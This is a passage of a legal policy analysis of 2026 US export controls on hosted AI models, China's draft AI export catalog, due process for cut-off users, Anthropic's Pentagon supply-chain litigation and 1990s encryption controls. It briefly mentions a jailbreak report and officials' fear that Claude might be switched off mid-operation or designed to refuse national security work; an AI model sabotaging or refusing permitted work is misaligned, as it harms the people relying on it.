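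The government would have a stronger case against some operators than others. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips to any destination if the chips are for a company headquartered in China. If a Malaysian data center bought 5,000 chips under a contract to serve one Beijing company for the chips' whole working life, one could argue that they were for that company from the start. In May 2025, BIS also warned that exporters might need a license if they knew a data center would train models for Chinese parties with military or weapons uses in mind. Neither argument works well against an operator that bought chips for general use and later rented some of them to a Chinese shopping site.

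In its guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS also told "bona fide" data center operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had, "until further notice." This assurance covered only operators who were otherwise following the rules, and it did not extend to new customers. Still, an operator that read it in June and kept its machines running had acted reasonably. If BIS penalized such an operator for the months before November, other companies would learn not to rely on its guidance.

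### China's Announcement No. 48

China has proposed controls on its own AI technology. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's catalog of technologies that companies may not export or need a license to export. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until November 15 to comment, and the ministries gave no date for the final version.

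A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three technical conditions, as Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A developer can check the first two before it starts training. The ranking is much harder to plan around because it depends on who does it and, like an added-risk trigger, on what competitors release. The draft also restricts models trained on China's "important data" and bans the export of those trained on its "core data." These are legal categories, and a lab that has collected text from millions of sources may not be certain it has avoided both.

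Rong applies the draft to four current models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft excludes technology that is already public, and the developers of the other three models have published their weights, so it would mainly affect ERNIE 5.0. Developers would need a license to publish restricted models in the future, but the ministry promises to issue it automatically and almost at once.

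The ministry has also taken a position on whether remote use of a model counts as an export, a question that divides American lawyers. A spokesperson quoted in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) said that once the catalog takes effect, letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface will not count as an export. Installing the model on machines abroad will, with automatic licenses for lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud. So a bank in Warsaw could send prompts to ERNIE 5.0 in China without anyone needing a license, but the model's developer would need one to install it on the bank's servers. The bank's lawyers can work that out from a public statement, while Anthropic's customers had nothing comparable to consult in June.

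In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson claimed that most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators and that the exceptions would make the policy more predictable. Officials had also heard from major companies before publishing the draft. These are advantages over the American rule, which bound companies before the public could comment. But the ministry plans to adjust the catalog as technology develops, so companies can't assume that today's thresholds will last.

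A recent deal shows why companies would want to know the limits in advance. Manus, an AI agent developed in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. By August, Manus had announced that it was independent again. Rong thinks the catalog could settle such questions before a sale by stating which technologies the government considers too important to let go.

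The catalog is still a draft, but a registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the final version comes into force. Companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any of the listed technologies, whether by transferring ownership abroad, licensing the technology for use abroad, or coming under foreign ownership or control. They must state who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and roughly how much it will cost. They do not have to wait for approval, so registration interferes with business much less than an export license requirement would.

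The ministry can also require registration in other situations by sending a notice. Like BIS's power to send "is informed" letters, this lets officials cover cases they hadn't foreseen, but it means companies can't learn the full scope of the duty from the published text. The consequences are milder, since a company that gets a notice has to fill in a form rather than shut down a service.

The registration requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on October 16. If a Chinese developer agreed in September to deliver unpublished weights to the Warsaw bank in the new year, it must register the deal even though this was not required when it signed. If the revised catalog takes effect before delivery, the developer may also need a license, so a careful bank would ask for a right to withdraw from the contract.

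## Notice, reasons and appeal for those cut off

Officials can get facts wrong even when the rules are clear. Under the November data center rule, an official could wrongly conclude that the firm in Warsaw has a parent company in Beijing. The firm would then need a way to show the mistake and get its access back.

### The parts of due process

Judge Henry Friendly listed eleven elements of a fair hearing in "Some Kind of Hearing" (1975), roughly in order of importance, starting with an unbiased tribunal. Six parts of due process matter most to someone who loses access to an AI service.

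The Warsaw firm needs *notice* from officials, so that it doesn't have to infer the decision from a failed login. It needs *reasons* specific enough to answer, such as "your majority shareholder is a company in Beijing" rather than just "national security". It needs *access to the evidence*, because officials may have relied on an old share register, and *a chance to answer*, so that it can send them the current one. It needs an *impartial decider* to read that answer, someone who neither made the original decision nor works for the person who did. Finally, it needs *review soon enough to matter*, because if it wins after eight months, its own customers will probably have left.

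### What export law gives a firm

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most American agencies to follow set procedures and lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), in 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts export control decisions from nearly all of the 1946 act. The exemption covers court review as well as notice and comment, so an exporter can't ask a judge to overturn a license requirement just because the evidence for it was weak.

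Congress requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to give companies notice and a formal hearing before they have to pay a fine, even one of $50,000. But BIS doesn't need to hold a hearing before it sends a letter that takes a service away from millions of people.

BIS has an internal appeal process, set out in Part 756 of its regulations. Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action can appeal in writing within 45 days to the Under Secretary who runs the agency. The Under Secretary may grant an informal hearing but doesn't have to, and may consider documents that the person appealing has never seen. The Under Secretary must decide within "a reasonable time" and give reasons, and the decision is final. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

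This procedure fits the June order badly. Lutnick signed the letter himself, so Kessler, the Under Secretary, would have had to overrule his boss to grant an appeal. The Department could also have argued that Part 756 covers only BIS's actions, not the Secretary's. Anthropic negotiated instead, and no appeal is on the public record.

### Getting past ECRA's limits on review

A company can still bring two kinds of claim in court: that the government violated the Constitution, or that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside the powers Congress gave them. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a criminal case under an earlier export statute, a federal appeals court read a similar exemption as leaving constitutional claims open. In 2025 the Supreme Court called an *ultra vires* claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass," meaning a desperate last attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

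In July 2020 BIS put Changji Esquel, a cotton-spinning company in Xinjiang, on the Entity List, accusing it of using forced labor by Uyghurs and other minorities. The company sued, denying the accusation and arguing that Congress hadn't authorized such listings on human rights grounds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the listing. It held that ECRA ruled out ordinary review and that the company had to show a violation of a clear and specific legal command. The court found no such violation because ECRA allows controls that serve foreign policy, which can include human rights. By then the government had also barred the company's goods from the United States under a separate law, so winning the case would not have restored its American sales.

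Anyone challenging an order like the one in June would face the same test. The argument that using a hosted model isn't an export is good, but a judge could accept it and still decide that the Department's reading wasn't a plain enough violation. The argument about § 4817 may have a better chance, because the statute expressly requires officials to identify the technology first.

Two other Chinese companies did better in 2021 because they were challenging the Defense Department, which had no such exemption. In January the Department put the smartphone maker Xiaomi on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies," which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Its main reasons were that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and AI and that its founder had received a Chinese state award. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the restrictions in March, finding the evidence too weak and the Department's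 reading of the law probably wrong. In May the Department agreed to remove Xiaomi. That month Contreras also blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping company. President Biden left both companies off the list that replaced the old one in June.

If BIS had made the same mistakes under ECRA, neither company could have won on those grounds.

### The constitutional right to an answer

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking anyone's liberty or property without due process, and American courts apply this protection to companies too. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used for training. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS*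 (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review the procedure, and that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Ralls then saw unclassified material and replied to it, but it never built the wind farms and sold the projects under a 2015 settlement.

The D.C. Circuit extended this reasoning in August 2026. The Defense Department had listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, as a Chinese military company, withdrawn the listing during a lawsuit, and relisted it the same day. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held for the court that Hesai had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before the relisting became final. The listing damaged Hesai's reputation and shut it out of certain government contracts, which together are enough to trigger due process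 under American law. Hesai didn't have to name a contract it had lost or prove that its answer would have changed the result.

The government argued that a company with advance notice might hide its ties to the Chinese state. Garcia replied that officials can postpone a hearing for such a reason only if they explain specifically how notice would cause the harm. They hadn't explained this, and Hesai already knew that the Department was interested in it.

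The government could resist applying these cases to exports by citing *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea in which the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. This is a serious argument against a company that wants to start selling abroad, but a weaker one against Anthropic, which also lost domestic sales, had contracts with existing customers and had to keep its own staff in California away from their work.

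### Who is left out

People affected by the June order had very different chances of challenging it.

| | Appeal within BIS | Claim that the order exceeded ECRA | Due process claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably | Possible, but hard to win | Reasonably strong |
| A Polish engineer at its California office | Possibly | Possible, but hard to win | Plausible |
| An American customer | Doubtful | Possible, but hard to win | Weak |
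| The firm in Warsaw | Doubtful | Possible, but hard to win | Almost none |

American customers have a weak due process claim because the order affected them only indirectly. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped funding care at a Philadelphia nursing home, and residents who would have to move asked for a hearing. The Supreme Court held that they had no constitutional right to one, because the government had acted against the home. Americans who used Fable were in a similar position, since the Department never told Anthropic to cut them off. The Polish engineer in California has a better argument, because the order was aimed at foreigners like her and the Fifth Amendment protects foreigners who live in the United States.

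It probably doesn't protect the firm in Warsaw. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court repeated that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. Hesai could sue partly because it does business in the United States and has a subsidiary there. A Chinese company on a Pentagon list may therefore have more right to an explanation than a Polish firm that is not suspected of wrongdoing.

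A provider can argue on its customers' behalf, but its interests differ from theirs. In June, Anthropic had good reason to seek a quick settlement because it would need to work with the same officials on its next model. A customer might have preferred a longer fight for a narrower rule that exempted allied countries.

### The Kadi judgments

European courts give foreigners more protection. In October 2001 the United Nations Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the European Union froze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008. It accepted that officials couldn't warn Kadi in advance, because he might have moved the money, but held that they should have told him the grounds when they froze his assets or as soon as possible afterwards. It also found that they had never shown him the evidence.

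The Court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that officials could repair the procedure. They sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and relisted him. In 2013 the Court ruled for him again. It held that judges must check whether at least one stated reason is specific enough and supported by evidence, and it found that none of the reasons against Kadi met that standard. By then the Security Council had removed him from its own list and created an ombudsperson to consider removal requests like his.

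If the EU barred the Warsaw firm or a firm in Riyadh from an AI service, either could use these judgments to demand reasons and evidence. Neither has a comparable right in the United States. But such challenges can be slow, and Kadi's took more than eleven years.

### Anthropic's supply chain case

Anthropic didn't sue over the June order, but it was already in court over how the Pentagon had treated it. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Amodei publicly refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do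 any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3 and notified the company by email the next day.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed.

In California, Anthropic won on nearly everything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, describes a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael as the government's entire rationale. Michael mainly worried that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic explained that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. The government didn't dispute this. The court concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if officials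 had asked before acting. It found no emergency that prevented them from asking. They also didn't need to keep the evidence secret, since the government later filed all of it publicly.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during a military conflict. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse certain national security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani,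 2026).

Katsas's concern about how Anthropic might train future models is harder to dismiss than the idea of a remote off switch, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't hear from Anthropic first. The 2018 act normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond, and it lets officials postpone both when the matter is urgent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, so it could probably have waited 30 days for a reply.

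On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and reply Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, even though the California court found the parallel designation unlawful.

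### Weighing the June order

The California court used a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court said judges should weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing that procedure. Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a hearing later and collect the benefits he had missed if he won.

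Anthropic had a large interest at stake in June. It lost 18 days of sales of its best models and, unlike Eldridge, had no prospect of recovering what it lost, because ECRA provides no compensation. But the interruption was temporary, and Anthropic could still sell its older models.

The risk of a mistake was also high, because officials relied mainly on day-old findings from one company. Even a short procedure would have been valuable, since testers could settle much of the dispute about the jailbreak within days. Such a procedure could also have led to a narrower order, such as one that let vetted partners keep Mythos 5.

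If the government was right about the danger, it had a very strong interest in preventing cyberattacks. But giving written reasons would have been little burden. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, report that officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met on Friday morning to discuss it. Officials could have written a page of reasons in that time.

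A hearing before the shutdown is a harder question, because the model would have stayed online in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that an order is a mistake that a hearing would catch, and *L* the loss from a mistaken shutdown during the time a hearing takes. Let *q* be the chance that the danger is real, and *H* the harm it could do in the same period if the model stays online. Ignoring the cost of the hearing itself, officials should hear the company first when

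*p* × *L* > *q* × *H*.

Suppose a hearing takes three days and a shutdown of that length costs $100 million. If the order has an even chance of being a mistake, hearing the company first saves $50 million on average. But if waiting carries a 5% chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, it costs $500 million on average, so officials should act before the hearing.

Once the model is offline, however, a hearing no longer leaves the public exposed, so the right side of the inequality falls to roughly zero. The left side grows every day that a mistaken order stays in force. The government's good argument for acting on June 12 therefore did not justify going without a hearing the following week.

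### Acting first and hearing later

Officials have the best case for acting before they give notice when a warning would defeat the purpose of the restriction. Garcia cites a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away. Notice that access to a dangerous model was about to end could likewise give spies time to use it.

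That is a reason not to warn users, but it doesn't justify withholding an explanation from Anthropic, which officials had already telephoned. They could have given the company their reasons in confidence and told customers as soon as the models were offline.

A later hearing also has to come quickly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court allowed the suspension without a prior hearing but required the state to provide a prompt one afterwards. Under New York's rules, the trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. Anthropic's customers had the same problem with an order that lasted 18 days.

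BIS already offers a quicker and more independent appeal in other emergencies than it gave Anthropic. When it believes that a company is about to break export rules, it can issue a *temporary denial order*, which cuts off the company's exports without warning. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision. The Under Secretary then has five more working days to decide.

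Even that procedure can take three weeks, which is too slow for a service with hundreds of millions of users. A hearing on a model might need written reasons within a day, evidence within three days and a decision within ten, with the restriction lapsing if officials miss the last deadline. Someone outside the Commerce Secretary's chain of command should decide, and should be able to narrow an order, because the most useful decision in June might have been to restore access for only some users. The government should have to justify the restriction, because customers don't know why it acted. Customers should also be able to submit evidence, at least in writing, because a hospital knows better than Anthropic what it loses when a model becomes unavailable.

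### Testing secret evidence

Sometimes officials can't show a company the evidence without exposing a spy or revealing that they have intercepted someone's messages. *Ralls* and *Hesai* guarantee access only to unclassified material, which doesn't help much if all the important evidence is classified.

Officials can provide an *unclassified summary*. They might disclose that a foreign military unit used a model in May, for example, without revealing how they know. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets judges approve such summaries. But officials write the first draft and may leave out facts that would help the other side, sometimes without realizing it.

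*Cleared counsel* are lawyers with security clearances who read the secret evidence on the company's behalf. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), an Oregon charity accused of supporting terrorism challenged the Treasury, and a federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have pursued either a summary of the evidence or access for a cleared lawyer. The charity still lost that part of the case because the judges thought neither would have changed the result. Britain has a similar system of "special advocates," who generally can't discuss the case with their client once they have read the secret material. An advocate who sees a log of a model's answers might therefore be unable to ask the company's engineers whether it is genuine.

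A judge can inspect the evidence in private. This protects secrets well, but the judge hears only one side and may not notice a technical mistake. If the judge in California had read Michael's memo alone, she might reasonably have believed that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely. She learned otherwise from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff.

Evidence about AI models is often easier to test than evidence about people. If officials believe that a prompt unlocks a dangerous ability, an independent tester can try it on the model and on competing models without learning who reported it. The test would settle much of the argument about how dangerous the prompt was, though not whether a foreign spy had used it.

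In June, secrecy was a poor excuse for withholding evidence about the jailbreak, because Anthropic already had Amazon's report. If the government also had classified intelligence about foreign users, it might have been able to share that intelligence with someone at the company, because the Pentagon's security agency had previously granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

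### Improper purpose

Officials can follow every step of a fair procedure and still use a restriction to punish a company for something else. In the supply chain case, the District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway, not just that it could have.

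The evidence was unusually direct. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance," and Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust it. Hegseth had also threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. After the designation, Michael told the company that a deal was very close.

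Retaliation is harder to prove for the June order. Lutnick didn't insult Anthropic in his letter, and Amazon's report gave officials an independent reason to worry. The limits on GPT-5.6 also suggest that the White House's concern wasn't limited to a company it disliked, although it treated OpenAI more gently and left GPT-5.5 alone. But Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks an objective observer could suspect personal animosity, but argues that the government needed a structured process even if its technical case was sound.

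In October, Emil Michael made the purpose of export controls a more pressing question. The Information asked him whether they were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, where he handles relations with AI companies. He cited past limits on encryption and on foreigners' use of technology, and said the government had other tools too, such as enforcement by the Justice Department. As an example, he said Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

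Keeping a company "in line" could mean restricting a dangerous model that the company won't withdraw. A government that can legally do that probably should, and saying so in advance makes the consequence more predictable. But the phrase could also mean making a company accept contract terms or stop criticizing officials. ECRA authorizes controls for national security and foreign policy, not as a general means of discipline. Michael works at the Pentagon and didn't sign the June letter, so his remarks are weak evidence of Lutnick's motives. They would be stronger evidence in a later case, especially if BIS restricted a company's model soon after the company had turned down a government contract.

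Courts can sometimes reject an official reason as a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason was contrived. But the challengers in that case sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company fighting an export order would probably have to prove a constitutional violation such as retaliation.

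Written reasons would make this easier, because officials would have to commit to one explanation when they act. They have offered several for the June order. Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military intelligence. Two days later, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In July, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). These explanations may all be true, but each would justify a different restriction. Fear of foreign military intelligence calls for limits on particular countries, and recklessness calls for better safeguards at Anthropic, but neither obviously requires cutting off a firm in Warsaw.

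## Encryption controls in the 1990s

When Emil Michael defended export controls as a way of keeping AI companies in line, he pointed to America's past limits on encryption. The government had dropped most of those limits by the end of 2000. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies and spies were once almost its only users, but by the 1990s banks, online shops and ordinary email users needed it too. After a decade of argument, the government settled on a rule that let companies plan ahead.

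### Licensing encryption as a munition

At the start of the decade, the State Department kept encryption software on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and body armor. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that each export needed its own license naming the customer, but companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who the customer was. Approval could take weeks or months, and officials could refuse a license even if the buyer could easily get a similar product elsewhere. They mainly wanted to protect American eavesdropping on foreign communications, which strong encryption would make much harder.

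In 1992 the National Security Agency agreed to faster export approval for certain products with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2^16) times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. A personal computer could already break 40-bit encryption in about a month. Companies found it expensive to make separate versions for home and abroad, so the export rules also weakened the products that Americans bought.

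### The move to the Commerce Department

In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Bureau's new rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996), still required a license for every country except Canada. But for two years it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop or market "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. A company had to submit a business plan, and the Bureau renewed permission every six months only if the company was meeting the plan's milestones. Lutnick made a similar bargain with Anthropic in June 2026.

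Clinton also barred companies from getting a control lifted by showing that their foreign rivals sold the same thing. He determined that exports could harm national security even where foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere, and that neither the public nor the courts could examine the question without exposing secrets.

The bargain didn't last the full two years. In September 1998 the government made 56-bit products easier to export and began to retreat from key recovery. By then, Diffie and Landau write, customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys.

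### Karn's floppy disk

Three Americans, meanwhile, had sued for the right to publish encryption code. One of them, a network engineer named Phil Karn, asked the State Department in February 1994 whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code for several strong encryption programs. Officials said yes within three weeks. He then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and they classified it as a munition. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) mocked this distinction because foreigners could type in the code from the book. The Department was supposed to answer appeals within 30 days, according to Karn, but it took about four months to reject his first and six to reject his second.

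In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn, who wanted to export a disk of encryption code. Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether the disk belonged on the munitions list. He assumed that the code was protected speech, but upheld the export restriction because officials were concerned with what the disk could do, not with the ideas on it. He refused to weigh Karn's argument that the same software was already available abroad, because doing so would have meant second-guessing the President's foreign policy.

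Days before Karn's appeal hearing, the government moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court for reconsideration. The case was still undecided in January 2000, when a new rule allowed the disk to be exported. Karn let the court dismiss the case, writing that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted."

### Bernstein's Snuffle

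Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short value that nobody can practically reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show how to build an encryption system around such a function, and wanted to publish an academic paper, the source code and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a license for all three. It cleared the paper only after he sued in 1995.

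Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein on the State Department's rules in 1996 and on the Commerce Department's in 1997. In the second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) called the procedural safeguards "woefully inadequate." Patel also thought the exception for printed code defeated the purpose of the controls, because the most dangerous adversaries would be the most willing to type the code into a computer.

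A panel of appeals judges agreed with her by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs. Requiring a license before publication was therefore a *prior restraint*, the kind of limit on speech that American courts distrust most. Fletcher found three faults in the licensing system:

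- Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific criteria.
- They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, and the agency only had to decide appeals "within a reasonable time."
- No court could review the final decision.

Fletcher confined the ruling to source code and expressed no opinion on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code to run it rather than read it, so exporting it is more like exporting a machine.

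The ruling never took effect. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the January 2000 rule came out before the rehearing. Bernstein went back to Patel and argued that the new rule was still too burdensome. In October 2002, the government told the court that it would not enforce several parts of the regulations, according to a press release from Bernstein that McCullagh (2002) circulated in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. Patel ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

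### Junger's website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license, but might need one for the electronic version. He also worried that he might have to keep foreign students out of his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*.

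A trial judge ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code. But the judges said that national security can outweigh free speech, in which case the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it. They did not decide whether the controls passed that test. The government had changed the rules after oral argument, so they sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new ones. The ACLU of Ohio lists no later developments in the case.

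### The January 2000 rule

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) replaced most case-by-case licensing with a one-time review. An American company that wanted to sell a new encryption program to a bank in Warsaw, for example, would usually need a single review of the program instead of a license.

1. The company sent the Bureau a technical description of the program and asked for a classification.
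2. The Bureau reviewed the program to decide which rules applied to it, "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction."
3. If the Bureau had not told the company otherwise within 30 days of receiving a complete request, the company could sell to the bank. If the request was complete on March 1, it could ship on March 31.
4. The company could then sell the program to any other private customer, with keys of any length, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. For some products it had to report its sales afterwards.

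Sales to foreign governments were more restricted. The company could sell the program to the Polish interior ministry without a license only if the Bureau classified it as a "retail" product, meaning roughly one that was widely sold and needed little support from the seller. Otherwise the company needed a license and could not sell to the ministry just by waiting 30 days.

Companies that changed only the length of a program's keys did not need a new review if an officer certified the change in a letter. People who published source code for anyone to use, as Karn and Bernstein wanted to, needed no review. They only had to email the Bureau a copy or the web address by the time they posted it.

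The Bureau could stop the 30-day clock if a company hadn't supplied information or if the review was "not proceeding in an appropriate fashion." Diffie and Landau reasonably object that officials could use such a vague phrase to treat companies differently. But a company no longer had to wait indefinitely for approval, and it could appeal a classification.

Criticism also improved the rule. Companies and privacy groups objected to a draft in late 1999, and the Commerce Department widened parts of it before publication, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). The Department then took comments for another 120 days, including from IBM, Microsoft and Citigroup. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration dropped both the 30-day wait and the distinction between private and government buyers for the European Union and eight other countries, including Poland.

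### Why the government gave way

The lawsuits probably explain the treatment of published source code better than the rest of the rule. After Bernstein's victory in May 1999, the Department of Commerce announced that its controls "remain in full effect." Four months later, Vice President Al Gore announced the new policy. Diffie and Landau think the government was glad to avoid a Supreme Court ruling, and changing the rules did keep all three cases from reaching a final judgment on the controls. But the judges had protected source code, while most companies sold object code, so the government could have lifted the controls on Bernstein's program and still required licenses for commercial software.

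Industry had more influence on the broader change. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and encryption was becoming essential to online business. Diffie and Landau, who worked for one such company, Sun Microsystems, don't count how many sales companies lost because of the controls, so the size of the losses is uncertain. The political pressure is better documented. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees that had to consider it. By changing the regulations itself rather than leaving it to Congress, the administration kept the power to change them again. Gore was also running for President and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

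Foreign products strengthened the companies' case. Open-source software made the controls harder to enforce, because programmers abroad could add strong encryption to an American program themselves. Foreign competition explains the October rule even better. In June 2000 the European Union ended most controls on encryption sent to its members and close partners, and the Clinton administration announced similar changes within weeks.

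Official thinking had shifted as well. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The military wanted to buy secure commercial software instead of paying for its own. The January rule still required licenses for many sales to foreign governments, whose messages American intelligence most wanted to read. This probably made the rest of the rule easier for the intelligence agencies to accept.

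### Which lessons apply to hosted models?

Hoefer writes that the debates after the encryption suits settled that the government can control intangible code. That is true in practice, but the courts never finally decided how far such controls could go. Anthropic could not simply reuse Bernstein's argument, because he wanted to publish text for other cryptographers to read, whereas Anthropic keeps Fable's code and weights to itself. Even a developer that publishes its weights would have a harder case than Bernstein, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn an idea. A company could argue that a model's answers are speech, but the encryption cases don't resolve that question.

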